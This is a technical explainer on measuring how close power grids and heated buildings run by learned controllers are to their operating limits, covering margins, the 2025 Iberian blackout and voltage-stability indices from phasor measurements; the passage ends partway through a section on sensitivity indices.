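# Measuring how close a system under a learned controller is to its operating limits

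## Limits, margins and learned controllers

Power grids, heating systems and factories all have conditions they must avoid. For example, a circuit breaker opens when its current exceeds its rating for too long, a transformer can overheat, and a grid loses its voltage when customers draw more power than its lines can deliver. An operating limit is a boundary on a system's state or loading beyond which the system suffers damage, trips (disconnects itself) or becomes unstable. A margin is the distance from the present state to an operating limit, in stated units and in a stated direction. An example is "another 40 megawatts of load in this district before the line trips". A report that all readings are normal doesn't give a margin, because it doesn't include the distance to a limit.

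Margins matter more as systems run closer to their limits. According to *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), electrification, the retirement of power stations that operators can turn up on demand, intermittent renewables and market liberalisation are pushing power grids closer to their limits. Some operators have also begun to let neural networks trained on data make control decisions. Nobody wrote down the rule such a network follows, and retraining can change it overnight, so a margin calculated before retraining may be wrong afterwards.

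### Plant, policy and closed loop

When a thermostat controls an electric heater in a room, the room and the heater are the plant, the physical system under control. The thermostat is the controller. It measures the air temperature and sets the heater's power, and the rule that turns its measurements into control actions is the policy. As the heater warms the air, the thermostat measures the change and turns the heater down. The plant and controller form a closed loop because each acts on the other.

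A standard simplified model of a heated room appears in a review by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (HVAC stands for heating, ventilation and air conditioning). Leaving out the warmth from people and sunshine, it reads

C · dT/dt = (T_out − T) / R + Q

where T is the room temperature, T_out the temperature outdoors, Q the heater's power, C the heat the room stores per degree and R the resistance of the walls to heat flow. When the room holds steady the left side is zero, and Q = (T − T_out) / R. Suppose R is 4 °C per kilowatt, the thermostat holds 20 °C, and the breaker trips if the heater draws more than 9 kW for more than a few minutes. At 0 °C outdoors the heater needs 5 kW, which leaves a margin of 4 kW. At −12 °C it needs 8 kW and the margin is 1 kW or, in other units, a further fall of 4 °C outdoors.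 The thermometer in the room shows 20 °C on both evenings.

A large building runs many such loops at once. The reference case in the review is a four-storey college building in Canada, where one air-handling unit serves seven zones through fans, dampers and a heating coil. An electronic valve sets the flow of hot water through the coil. Neighbouring loops can disturb one another, so the plant for one controller includes the effects of the others.

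The grid case is voltage regulation on a feeder, the stretch of network that carries power from a substation to customers. Voltage along the feeder falls as load grows and rises when rooftop solar panels export power. Operators typically keep it within 5% of its nominal value, since equipment can fail or disconnect outside that band. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (Akter and Nazaripouya, 2026) describes a policy whose inputs are the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, loads or equipment meet), the switch positions of the capacitor banks, the charge in the batteries, and the load and solar output. Its outputs are switching commands for the capacitors and power settings for the batteries. Both devices can supply reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that flows back and forth without doing net work and helps keep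 voltage up.

Either loop can be written as x_{t+1} = F(x_t, π(x_t), w_t), where x is the plant's current state, π is the policy, w stands for disturbances such as weather and demand, and F is the physics. The next state depends on F and π together.

### Per unit, phasors and PMUs

Grid engineers usually quote voltages in per unit (pu), a quantity divided by its rated or base value. Both 104.5 kV on a 110 kV network and 380 V on a 400 V network are 0.95 pu, so relative sags can be compared across voltage levels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) counts anything under 0.95 pu as low voltage and takes 1.05 pu as the maximum acceptable. By those limits, a bus at 0.97 pu has a margin of 0.02 pu downwards and 0.08 pu upwards.

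Alternating voltage is a wave that repeats 50 or 60 times a second. A phasor describes the wave with two numbers, its magnitude and an angle showing how far through its cycle the wave is at a reference instant. On a high-voltage line, the difference in angle between the two ends largely determines how much power flows.

A phasor measurement unit (PMU) reports the magnitude and angle of voltage and current with a precise time stamp. Angles from two distant substations can be compared only if the units share a clock, because on a 50 Hz grid a timing error of 56 microseconds shifts an angle by one degree. *Advancements in AI-Driven Approaches for Grid Stability Monitoring* (Ćosić and Vokony, 2025) lists PMUs among the established tools for monitoring stability. Another is SCADA, the older supervisory system that collects field readings, usually every few seconds and without synchronised angles.

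### Why an anomaly score is not a margin

An anomaly score measures how unusual the present readings are compared with past ones. It is easy to compute for almost any system, but a low score does not necessarily mean the system is safe.

An anomaly score does not measure how close a system is to its limit. For example, a detector on the electric heater could score how far the power is from its usual value for the weather, as a multiple of the usual scatter, say 0.25 kW. On the −12 °C evening the heater draws its usual 8 kW, so the score is zero, although the breaker is 1 kW from tripping. On a mild day at 10 °C the usual draw is 2.5 kW. If somebody leaves a window open and the effective resistance of the walls halves, the draw doubles to 5 kW. The score is then ten, although the heater is still 4 kW below the breaker's limit.

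Feedback makes the first kind of mistake likely. A good controller holds the monitored quantity at its target by using some other resource. For example, a policy might keep every bus on a feeder at 1.00 pu using capacitors and batteries that can supply up to 3 megavars of reactive power. This might take 1 megavar in the morning and 2.8 by evening, with identical voltages at both times. Once the feeder needs another 0.2 megavars, the devices reach their limit, and the voltage starts to fall with the next increase in load. If such evenings are common, even a detector that tracks reactive power will have learned to treat 2.8 megavars as normal.

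Voltage stability, in the definition that Ćosić and Vokony quote, is the ability of a grid to keep steady voltages near nominal at all buses after a disturbance. Even normal present readings therefore do not show how the grid would respond to losing a line.

Retraining a controller can also make anomaly detection misleading. A new policy may switch capacitors at different hours or charge batteries in a different order, so the readings look unusual compared with the old record even if the new policy keeps the feeder further from its limits. Refitting the detector to the new behaviour stops the alarms whether or not the margin has shrunk. Anomaly detection is still worth running beside a margin calculation because it can catch a broken sensor that would otherwise make the calculated margin wrong.

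### What makes a controller "learned"

The usual controller in industry is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It sets its output from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, each multiplied by a fixed number. An engineer can work out much of what the loop will do from those three numbers. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues report that PID remains the most widely adopted type because it is simple, robust and cheap.

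A learned controller follows a policy trained on data or in simulation, and its owner may retrain it in service. The policy is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the method behind most research systems, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and shifts the weights towards actions that score higher. Akter and Nazaripouya's reward, for instance, subtracts points for power lost in the lines, needless capacitor switching and heavy battery discharge, while a separate penalty covers voltages outside the band. Other controllers learn by imitation, in which engineers compute good settings for past conditions and train a network to reproduce them.

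Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four roles for a learned policy in building control. It can tune the three gains of a PID controller, replace that controller, work together with model predictive control (which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant), or only choose setpoints and schedules. Where an inner PID loop remains, it is also part of the closed loop, so a margin that takes account of the controller has to include it.

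Engineers can retrain the network offline on newer records and install the new weights, or adapt it after the plant changes, such as when a battery is added to the feeder. A more ambitious option is to let the controller keep learning while it runs. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a deployment at a research factory, reports that this appears feasible for the system it studied, provided there are methods for safe exploration (trying unfamiliar actions without causing harm) and for learning from few trials.

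Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that a policy in a closed loop affects the states it later encounters. Small errors can compound, so a policy whose every decision looks sound can still carry the system over a limit many steps later.

### Where learned controllers stand in 2026

Utilities report using AI routinely, mostly for forecasting, inspection and advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs, and adds that outputs nobody can audit hold back wider use. The Texas grid operator's white paper, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), describes machine learning that gives control-room staff real-time recommendations. A person or a conventional controller still operates the equipment,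 but errors in these tools can affect margins. At the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper, a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can mean a difference of about 100 megawatts in demand, according to its finance chief in Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* (2026).

Nobody has a full count of how utilities use AI. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and conceded that the extent of that use "remains unclear", Utility Dive reports.

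Some systems in daily service are more directly involved in control. Chubu Electric Power Grid in Japan has used a learned method for voltage control in the Nagano region since 16 May 2023. Fukuzawa, Asami and Osaki (2026) explain in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence for Voltage and Reactive Power Control* that the company computed the best settings for a year of historical grid data and trained its models on them. The models now use live data to produce settings for generator voltages, transformer taps and reactive-power devices. The company's engineers say the method helps operators achieve optimal control "with the assistance of AI", which could describe either an advisory tool or an automatic one. In China, an AI platform launched in July 2026 covers forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and trading for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. In Xinhua's *China leverages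 AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), its operator cites a gain in planning, saying that analysing river inflow and drawing up an operating plan takes about 10 minutes, down from one to two hours.

The clearest recent case of closed-loop control is a pilot by State Grid Zhejiang. On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged in Xinchang County in eastern China, a dispatch agent built with reinforcement learning ordered hydropower units to stop and changed the operating mode of five lines, which ended a reverse flow of power. Xinhua Silk Road's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that the agent responded instantly and that local use of renewable energy rose by about 32% from the year before. These results come from a state-owned company through a state news agency, and they don't show how close the lines came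 to their limits.

Beyond such pilots, learned grid control is still mostly research. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes real-world deployment as limited and safety as a fundamental barrier, because standard training maximises average reward and offers no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action in a rare disturbance. Good results in simulation can also come from an easy test. In *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a controller named Grid Mind and tested it on tens of thousands of scenarios in a standard 14-bus model, where it performed promisingly. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* re-examined the experiment. Even with every load at 120% of nominal, the lowest voltage in that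 model was about 1.01 pu, which is 0.06 pu above the lower limit, and the agent had in effect learned two sets of generator settings that between them worked for every scenario. A high success rate in this test therefore gives little evidence of how the controller would behave near low voltage.

Buildings are a safer place to test learned controllers, and researchers have put them into real homes, as the title of *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) indicates. But *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) finds that most studies in building automation, traffic management, railways and river regulation still test only in simulation.

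### What a margin calculation needs

A margin calculation may use measurements, a model of the plant, and access to the policy, and it always needs the limit itself. For the heater, subtracting the power meter's 8 kW reading from the breaker's 9 kW rating gives a margin of 1 kW, with no need for a model or access to the policy. Restating that margin as a 4 °C fall in outdoor temperature requires a model of the plant, in this case the wall resistance R.

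A learned thermostat might instead let the room cool to 16 °C overnight and warm it back to 20 °C in an hour. If the room stores 0.5 kilowatt-hours per degree, warming it by 4 °C in an hour takes an extra 2 kW on top of the heat lost through the walls. At −12 °C outdoors, the total climbs from 9 kW to 10 kW during that hour and the breaker trips, although holding a steady 20 °C would have left 1 kW to spare. Predicting the trip requires knowing what the learned policy will do, in addition to the meter reading at midnight and the model of the room.

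There are two ways to find out what a learned controller will command. An engineer can query the policy with made-up states and record the commands it returns, which works even if the vendor doesn't disclose the network's weights but covers only the states the engineer tries. If the weights are available, the engineer can also use them to calculate bounds on the output over a whole range of states at once.

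Marzari and colleagues make a related distinction between checking one decision and checking a sequence of decisions. Checking whether a network f gives an unsafe command for any state in a set X requires only the network and the set. A grid engineer could check this way whether the policy ever switches a capacitor off while a nearby bus is below 0.96 pu. To check whether the feeder will leave its voltage band within the next ten minutes, the engineer also needs a model of the feeder, because each command changes the state that the next one responds to.

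Whether a margin can still be computed when the policy is a neural network depends on what its formula requires. A formula that uses only measurements is the same for any controller. A formula that uses a plant model depends on how well the model matches the plant, including any automatic responses built into the plant. A calculation that uses the policy applies to one set of weights, so it must be rerun after every update. If the owner won't release the weights, only versions of the calculation that query the policy can be used.

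## Choosing the limit, the direction of stress and the response to count

The heater's margin of 1 kW assumed that the limit was the breaker's rating, the stress was colder weather, nothing else had failed, and the thermostat kept holding 20 °C. On a power grid, engineers have to choose each of these, and two who choose differently can report opposite margins for the same grid at the same moment. They need to settle these choices before they pick a formula.

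### Limits in equipment, relays and physics

An equipment rating marks where damage begins. It usually depends on how long the load lasts, because a cable or transformer heats up slowly and can carry a modest overload for some minutes without harm.

A protection setting is a number that an engineer enters in a relay, the device that disconnects equipment when a measurement goes out of range. The grid loses the equipment at that number even if the equipment is working properly. Loss of stability is the point beyond which the network has no steady state. Engineers can't look this point up as they can a setting, so they have to calculate it from a model or from measurements.

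The nearest of these limits is the one that matters, and it may be set by a protection relay. An engineer can change a relay's setting in an afternoon, whereas changing a physical limit usually takes new equipment or a different way of running the grid.

A relay's limit consists of a threshold, a delay and a place of measurement. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, define the overvoltage margin of a plant as

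h = V_trip − z

where V_trip is the relay's threshold and z is the voltage at the point where the relay measures it. That point is often inside the plant, behind a transformer. If the transformer's ratio is n and the transmission voltage is V_t, both in per unit, then z is roughly V_t / n, ignoring the voltage drop in the transformer itself. Suppose the transmission side is at 1.045 pu and the relay trips at 1.10 pu. With n = 1 the margin is 0.055 pu. If someone set the ratio to 0.95 during an earlier spell of low voltage, the relay measures 1.10 pu and the margin is zero, although the transmission voltage is the same.

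Where the measurement is made also determines what data an operator needs. Albustami and Taha tested their method on four simulated grids with 185 possible events. With direct readings from inside the plants, they could certify that 110 of the events would cause no further trips. With only transmission-side readings, the data for 98% of the plants were too poor to show that any margin existed.

### The direction of stress

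A margin is a distance along a path, so its definition must include the path. Planners often use rising load, asking how much more a district can take. Other paths are a sudden disturbance, such as a large plant switching off, and the loss of a line. Voltage has an upper and a lower limit, so a change that moves it away from one moves it towards the other.

*The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains why light loading tends to raise voltage. A line's capacitance produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage, which hardly changes with load. Its inductance consumes reactive power in proportion to the square of the current, which changes a lot. A line that produces 100 megavars and consumes 150 at full current draws a net 50 from the grid, which lowers the voltage. At half the current it consumes only 37.5 megavars, so it supplies a net 62.5 to the grid, which raises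 the voltage.

### Intact system or after an outage

Two parallel lines, each able to carry 300 MW, share a flow of 400 MW. With both in service, the margin is 200 MW. If one trips, the other must carry all 400 MW, so the post-outage margin is −100 MW. Grid operators normally plan for the post-outage margin under a rule called N-1, which requires the system to survive the loss of any single element. The worst credible outage is the single loss that leaves the smallest margin.

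A post-outage margin covers only the outages on the operator's list, and it is out of date as soon as one of them happens. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, describes an example in *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire took a 400 kV line out of service, and a couple of minutes later generation in one part of the system fell unexpectedly and overloads began to grow. A margin calculated for the loss of that line alone would not have covered the fall in generation.

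### Whose response counts, and in what units

Suppose a relay has 0.020 pu of margin and a disturbance would raise its voltage by 0.030 pu if no controller reacted. With no response, the margin after the disturbance is −0.010 pu. If the installed policy can pull the voltage back by 0.005 pu before the relay acts, the margin with that policy, called the policy margin, is −0.005 pu and the plant still trips. If the best possible controller could pull it back by 0.015 pu, the margin with that controller, called the best-response margin, is +0.005 pu and the plant survives. A large gap between these two margins means that a better policy could help without new equipment.

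A response counts only if it arrives in time. In one of Albustami and Taha's simulations, on a 156-bus grid, disconnecting a single load caused four plants to trip. Ordering the plants to absorb 73 megavars more prevented all four trips. The grid also had 400 megavars of manually switched reactors (coils that absorb reactive power), but these didn't help because they took 30 seconds to connect and the relays needed only 50 milliseconds to trip the plants. In another simulation, the voltage passed a relay's threshold within 5 milliseconds, and the fastest device on the grid took 20 milliseconds to start, so no policy could have prevented that trip.

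The choice of units depends on who will use the margin. A protection engineer wants volts, a dispatcher wants megawatts or megavars, and anyone who has to intervene wants seconds. Converting between these units requires a model. If every 100 megavars of lost absorption raises the voltage at a relay by 0.01 pu, a margin of 0.02 pu corresponds to 200 megavars. If the voltage is climbing by 0.001 pu a second, the same margin lasts 20 seconds, which is too short for a reactor that takes 30 seconds to connect.

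### The blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power on 28 April 2025, within about 90 seconds of the first trips. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), describe the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

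Half an hour earlier, power and voltage on the grid had twice swung back and forth for several minutes. Operators damped these oscillations by reconnecting lines and cutting exports. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report, notes that these measures also pushed voltages up. The lines were now more lightly loaded, and operators had disconnected some reactors while voltages were low. By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kV.

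Over the next 48 seconds, the output of large renewable plants fell by about 500 MW. These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a set proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that the fall in output reduced this absorption by about 100 megavars.

At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, which disconnected 355 MW of generation and 165 megavars of reactive power absorption. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW tripped near Badajoz, and another 928 MW tripped across five provinces within about two seconds. Each loss of absorption raised the voltage at the remaining plants. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe.

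Automatic load shedding then disconnected customers, as it is designed to do when generation runs short. Bialek explains that this made the overvoltage worse, because it removed loads that absorbed reactive power and further reduced the power flowing through the lines, but that blocking it would not have prevented the blackout. The last link to France disconnected at 12:33:24.

### The 435 kV ceiling and the relays below it

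Press accounts contrast a Spanish ceiling of 435 kV with a European standard of 420 kV, and the legal texts confirm both figures. The voltage table in regjeringen.no's *Vedlegg til forslag til forordning*, a draft annex to the EU's regulation on grid operation, sets the upper limit for 400 kV networks in continental Europe at 1.05 pu (420 kV). The European Commission's *Artikel 27 VO (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the German text of one article of that regulation, makes an exception for Spain. If the Spanish operator requires power plants to stay connected between 1.05 and 1.0875 pu (435 kV) without a time limit, it must also take that wider range into account when running the grid. Portugal kept to 420 kV. The Spanish ceiling predates the regulation, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, traces it to a Spanish operating procedure from 1998.

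Spanish rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service, Power Magazine reports. A grid at its permitted maximum of 435 kV could therefore have a margin of only 0 or 5 kV before plants were allowed to disconnect. With a 420 kV ceiling, the margin would have been 15 or 20 kV. The panel recommended that Spain adopt the common range of 380 to 420 kV.

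Even that gap would have been misleading, because many relays tripped earlier than the rules allowed. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at 417.9 kV, below both ceilings. According to Bialek, transmission voltages in Spain stayed under 435 kV until 12:33:18, when about 2,000 MW had already tripped. The panel found that overvoltage settings at some plants were below the required limits, and that some relays tripped instantly where a delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation reports at least ten trips that broke the applicable requirements. The total may be higher, since the panel could not determine why most of the trips in the 928 MW group occurred.

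When the protection at Granada operated, subtracting 417.9 kV from 435 kV would have given a margin of 17.1 kV, but 435 kV was the wrong limit to use.

The usual outage check did not reveal the danger either. The system was N-1 secure according to that morning's coordination calculations. Such checks generally cover line flows and transmission voltages once the grid has settled after an outage, but not the relays inside power plants.

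Whether an excursion counts as a violation can also depend on how long it lasts. Voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 pu for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). Spain had no voltage violation under Europe's incident classification, which counts one only after 30 seconds.

### Voltage control that did not arrive

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's central finding, "the non-effectiveness of voltage control within the Spanish power system". Much of the equipment that could have helped was already installed. The ENTSO-E slides show that about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and staff could not switch in the rest by hand quickly enough. The renewable plants had inverters that could control voltage, but the rules did not require them to.

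Conventional power stations did have that duty, and several fell short of it. Bialek writes that they delivered less than 75% of the absorption demanded, but according to the slides, a generator was supposed to match its reference value at least 75% of the time, and some did not. The difference affects any margin calculated on the assumption that these generators will respond, because a generator that always delivers three quarters of the requested amount is easier to plan around than one that is sometimes absent.

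A margin that counted all of this equipment would have been far too large. It would have been close to a best-response margin for a grid with faster switches and different rules, but the operator needed the margin for the controls in service at the time. Trade associations quoted in PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) say that a revised procedure allowing Spanish renewables to help control voltage took full effect on 17 March 2026. A margin calculated for the old fixed-ratio behaviour is now out of date, just as a learned controller's margin would be after retraining.

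The report lists no learned controller among its root causes. The controls it found at fault were fixed ratios, poorly chosen settings and switches that a person had to operate.

### Why a low-voltage index would have missed it

The blackout also suggests that a voltage index built to warn of collapse under heavy load can't show how close a system is to an upper voltage limit, although this is an inference from the evidence and not a finding of the panel. Such an index measures the distance to low-voltage collapse, and it may improve while the distance to the upper limit shrinks.

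For example, suppose a line can deliver at most 1,000 MW and the voltage at its far end is 1.085 pu with no load. For a simple line without reactive load, the standard equations give a far-end voltage of about 0.97 pu at 800 MW and 1.08 pu at 200 MW. As the load falls from 800 to 200 MW, the margin to collapse grows from 200 to 800 MW, but the margin to a relay set at 1.10 pu shrinks from 0.13 to 0.02 pu, so an operator watching only the margin to collapse would conclude that the grid was getting safer.

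Most established tools measure the margin to undervoltage. Bialek writes that engineers usually analyse voltage stability from the undervoltage side, and that overvoltage has attracted less research. Albustami and Taha class the standard static methods as measures of loadability (how much more load the network can carry) that leave out overvoltage relays. Such an index can still suit a winter evening with heavy demand, but a grid that also has days when overvoltage is the risk needs a margin in each direction.

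Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, on 18 May 2025, North Macedonia also had one. Its grid voltage had exceeded the 420 kV limit, and all of its 400/110 kV transformers had tripped (ENTSO-E, 2026).

### A specification to fill in

The table is a form for recording these choices, filled in for an imaginary solar plant on a grid where a learned controller sets the reactive power of several plants.

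| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and place | What is measured, and exactly where | Voltage at the plant's own relay, behind its transformer |
| Limit | Value, delay, and whether it comes from a rating, a relay or a stability calculation | Relay trips at 1.10 pu after 50 milliseconds |
| Direction of stress | The change that uses up the margin | A neighbouring plant trips and stops absorbing reactive power |
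| State of the network | Intact, or after which outage | Largest nearby reactor out of service |
| Response counted | None, the installed policy or the best possible controller, with the slowest action allowed | Installed policy, weights of 1 December; nothing that starts later than 50 milliseconds |
| Units | The unit of the limit, and one that an operator can act on | Per unit at the relay; megavars of lost absorption |
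| Expiry | What makes the figure invalid | New weights, a changed relay setting or transformer ratio, any outage |

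## Estimating voltage margin from local phasor measurements

When rising load pushes a grid towards voltage collapse, an engineer can estimate the margin from one PMU at the substation that feeds the load. The method needs no model of the grid and no access to any controller. Vu and colleagues (1999) described it in *Use of local measurements to estimate voltage-stability margin*, noting that any scheme run from a control centre depends on long-distance data links.

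The method replaces everything upstream of the bus with a Thévenin equivalent, which is a single voltage source E in series with an impedance Zth. Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in an alternating-current circuit. It is a complex number whose real part is resistance and whose imaginary part, reactance, shifts the current in time relative to the voltage. When Zth is small, the grid is strong, and the voltage hardly falls when customers draw more current.

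### The impedance-matching rule

Let the load be an impedance ZL with angle φ, and let θ be the angle of Zth. The current is E / (Zth + ZL), and the active power reaching the load works out as

P = E² cos φ / ( |ZL| + |Zth|² / |ZL| + 2 |Zth| cos(θ − φ) )

If the load's angle stays fixed, only the first two terms in the denominator change with the size of the load. Their sum is smallest when |ZL| = |Zth|, so the power peaks there. When customers switch on more equipment, they lower |ZL| and receive more power until the load reaches this peak. Past it, they receive less because the voltage falls faster than the current rises.

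If E is 1.0 pu, the grid has a reactance of 0.25 pu and no resistance, and the load is 1.2 pu at unity power factor (no reactive power), the load voltage V satisfies V⁴ − V² + (0.25 × 1.2)² = 0. The solution on the normal side of the peak is V² = 0.9, so V is 0.949 pu. The load impedance is V²/P = 0.75 pu, three times the grid's, so the ratio |Zth|/|ZL| is one third. The maximum load is E²/(2 × 0.25) = 2.0 pu, which leaves a margin of 0.8 pu.

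In this circuit, a ratio of r means the load is 2r/(1 + r²) times the maximum, rather than r times. A ratio of one third therefore means 60% of the maximum load, and one half means 80%. If an operator sets an alarm at 0.5, only 20% of the maximum load is left when it goes off.

Reactive power uses up the margin quickly. Begovic, Peerzada and colleagues (2018), in *Locational Accuracy of VIP Indices for Voltage Collapse Margin Estimation*, give the maximum apparent power (voltage times current) for any power factor as

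S_max = E² / ( 2 [ |Zth| + R cos φ + X sin φ ] )

where R and X are the resistance and reactance in Zth. At a power factor of 0.95, with the load absorbing reactive power, the example grid can deliver only 1.45 pu of active power, and the margin above 1.2 pu shrinks from 0.8 to 0.25.

In *Synchrophasor-Based Real-Time Voltage Stability Index*, Gong, Schulz and Guzmán (2005) therefore calculate three margins: one for active power with reactive power held fixed, one for reactive power with active power held fixed, and one for both growing together. They divide each margin by its own maximum and report the smallest result. In the unity-power-factor example, the first and third results are both 0.4. The second margin, before division, is 0.64 pu of reactive load.

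### Finding E and Zth from successive samples

The PMU measures the voltage V and current I at the bus but not E or Zth. They are linked by E = V + Zth · I. The unknowns are four real numbers, the two parts of E and the two parts of Zth, and one sample of V and I supplies only two equations. A second sample, taken after the load has changed, supplies the other two. Subtracting one from the other removes E and leaves

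Zth = −(V₂ − V₁) / (I₂ − I₁)

In the example, at a load of 1.2 pu the phasors are V₁ = 0.9 − 0.3j and I₁ = 1.2 − 0.4j, where j marks the imaginary part. At 1.6 pu they are V₂ = 0.8 − 0.4j and I₂ = 1.6 − 0.8j. The formula gives Zth = 0.25j, the correct reactance, and substituting it back gives E = 1.0.

The formula works only if the load changed and the grid did not. If E drops by 2% while the load impedance stays at 0.75, voltage and current both drop by 2%, and the formula gives −0.75, the negative of the load impedance. The index uses magnitudes, so it equals exactly 1, its value at collapse, even though the system is not at collapse.

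An uncorrected estimate also drifts towards minus the load impedance when the grid frequency differs from the PMU's reference frequency, because the voltage and current phasors then turn together. For example, if a grid runs at 50.01 Hz and the PMU measures angles against a 50 Hz reference, both phasors turn by 3.6 degrees a second. Abdelkader corrects for this drift in *Online Thevenin's Equivalent Using Local PMU Measurements*, as do Goklani, Narendra and Nayak in *Real-Time System Strength Estimation using PMU Data for Modern Grids*.

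Noise is the other difficulty, especially when the load changes only slightly. A 1% rise in the example's load changes the current by 0.015 pu and the voltage by less than 0.004 pu. An error of 0.001 pu in the voltage change could shift the estimated reactance by 0.067 pu, more than a quarter of its true value. With a 10% rise in load, the same error shifts the estimate by less than 3%.

Practical versions collect many samples and choose the E and Zth that minimise the sum of squared mismatches, the method of least squares. For N samples the answer is

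Zth = −Σ (V_k − V̄)(I_k − Ī)* / Σ |I_k − Ī|²

where the bars mark averages over the window and the asterisk reverses the sign of the imaginary part. The denominator measures how far the current moved. If it hardly moved, the formula divides by a number close to zero.

A longer measurement window averages out more noise and captures more load variation, but the grid may also change during the window, and after a disturbance it mixes samples from before and after. *A Survey of Voltage Stability Indicators Based on Local Synchronized Phasor Measurements* (Hagmar, Le and colleagues, 2018), a review from Chalmers University and the Swedish grid operator, concludes that this compromise makes the method slower, less accurate or both. *Local Identification of Voltage Emergency Situations* (Vournas and Van Cutsem, 2008) notes that many published tests used smoothly rising load, which ordinary margin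 software already handles well.

Several variants reduce the problem without removing it. One sets the resistance to zero, which leaves three unknowns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Real-Time Voltage Stability Assessment for Power Systems* (2020) gives the justification, that reactance exceeds resistance at high-voltage buses. Another variant, which Hagmar and colleagues describe, avoids angles by using the relation

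E² = V² + I²|Zth|² + 2PR + 2QX

with the magnitudes of voltage and current and the load's active and reactive power, P and Q, from three or more samples. For very quiet periods, when the load's movements are smaller than the noise, *Thévenin Equivalent Parameters Identification Based on Statistical Characteristics of System Ambient Data* (2024) proposes working from the statistics of the small random fluctuations.

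Gong and colleagues do without the window by calculating the equivalent from a map of the network and simultaneous PMU readings at many buses. The result is up to date at every snapshot, but it depends on communications and on an accurate record of which lines are in service.

### What a single source and impedance leave out

Even a perfect estimate describes the grid only as it is now, and calculating the margin means extrapolating to a much heavier load. Begovic and colleagues tested this extrapolation on a standard nine-bus model, raising all loads together until the voltage collapsed at 1.53 times the starting load. The estimates from the four load buses disagreed, even though they all measured the distance to the same collapse. Bus 9 was consistently the most accurate and bus 8 the least.

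The ranking also changed in a second run, when one generator reached its reactive power limit at 1.68 times the starting load and could no longer hold its voltage. The system's margin immediately fell by more than half, and bus 8 became the most accurate location. An operator therefore cannot simply pick the best bus in advance and put the PMU there.

Karatas, Jóhannsson and Nielsen (2018), in *Improved Voltage Stability Boundary Monitoring*, simulated a collapse that impedance matching missed. Their five-bus grid lost a capacitor at 5 seconds, and a transformer then kept adjusting to restore its customers' voltage. At 127.2 seconds the load passed the maximum the grid could deliver, and at 154 seconds the system blacked out without the two impedances ever matching. One generator ran at constant mechanical power with no automatic voltage control, so its angle shifted as the load impedance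 fell, and E fell with it. Impedance matching assumes that E is constant, so the calculated maximum was too high. A version that allowed for the change in E detected the instability 26.8 seconds before the blackout.

The type of load also matters, because the point of maximum power and the point of collapse are different for loads that depend on voltage. Heaters, for example, draw less power at low voltage, while many motor drives and power supplies draw roughly the same. *Local Measurement Based Robust Voltage Stability Index* (2022) presents an index that reaches zero at collapse rather than at maximum power. It needs only one snapshot, but the engineer has to supply the properties of the adjoining lines and a model of how the load responds to voltage.

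### Line, sensitivity and tap-changer indices

Engineers have proposed dozens of alternatives, and *A Comprehensive Review on the Modelling and Significance of Stability Indices* covers 34 of them. Most of those that use local phasors fall into three families besides the Thévenin one.

Line indices use measurements from both ends of a line whose reactance X is known. If V_s is the voltage at the sending end, and P and Q are the active and reactive power arriving at the other end, the equation for the receiving voltage has a solution only while

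L = 4X²P² / V_s⁴ + 4XQ / V_s² ≤ 1

If the example's 0.25 pu reactance were a single line, L would be 0.36 at a load of 1.2 pu, 0.64 at 1.6 pu and 1 at the maximum of 2.0 pu. Calculating L doesn't require a window of measurements because the reactance comes from records, but a wrong entry in those records makes the index wrong. One line's index also gives little information about a district that several lines feed. For that case, *Monitoring voltage collapse margin by measuring the area voltage* (2013) combines the lines of a corridor into one equivalent, with an alarm at, for example, 80% of the maximum apparent power.

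Sensitivity indices measure how the bus responds to a small change. A simple form, using magnitudes only, is

s = 1 + (ΔV / V) / (ΔI / I)

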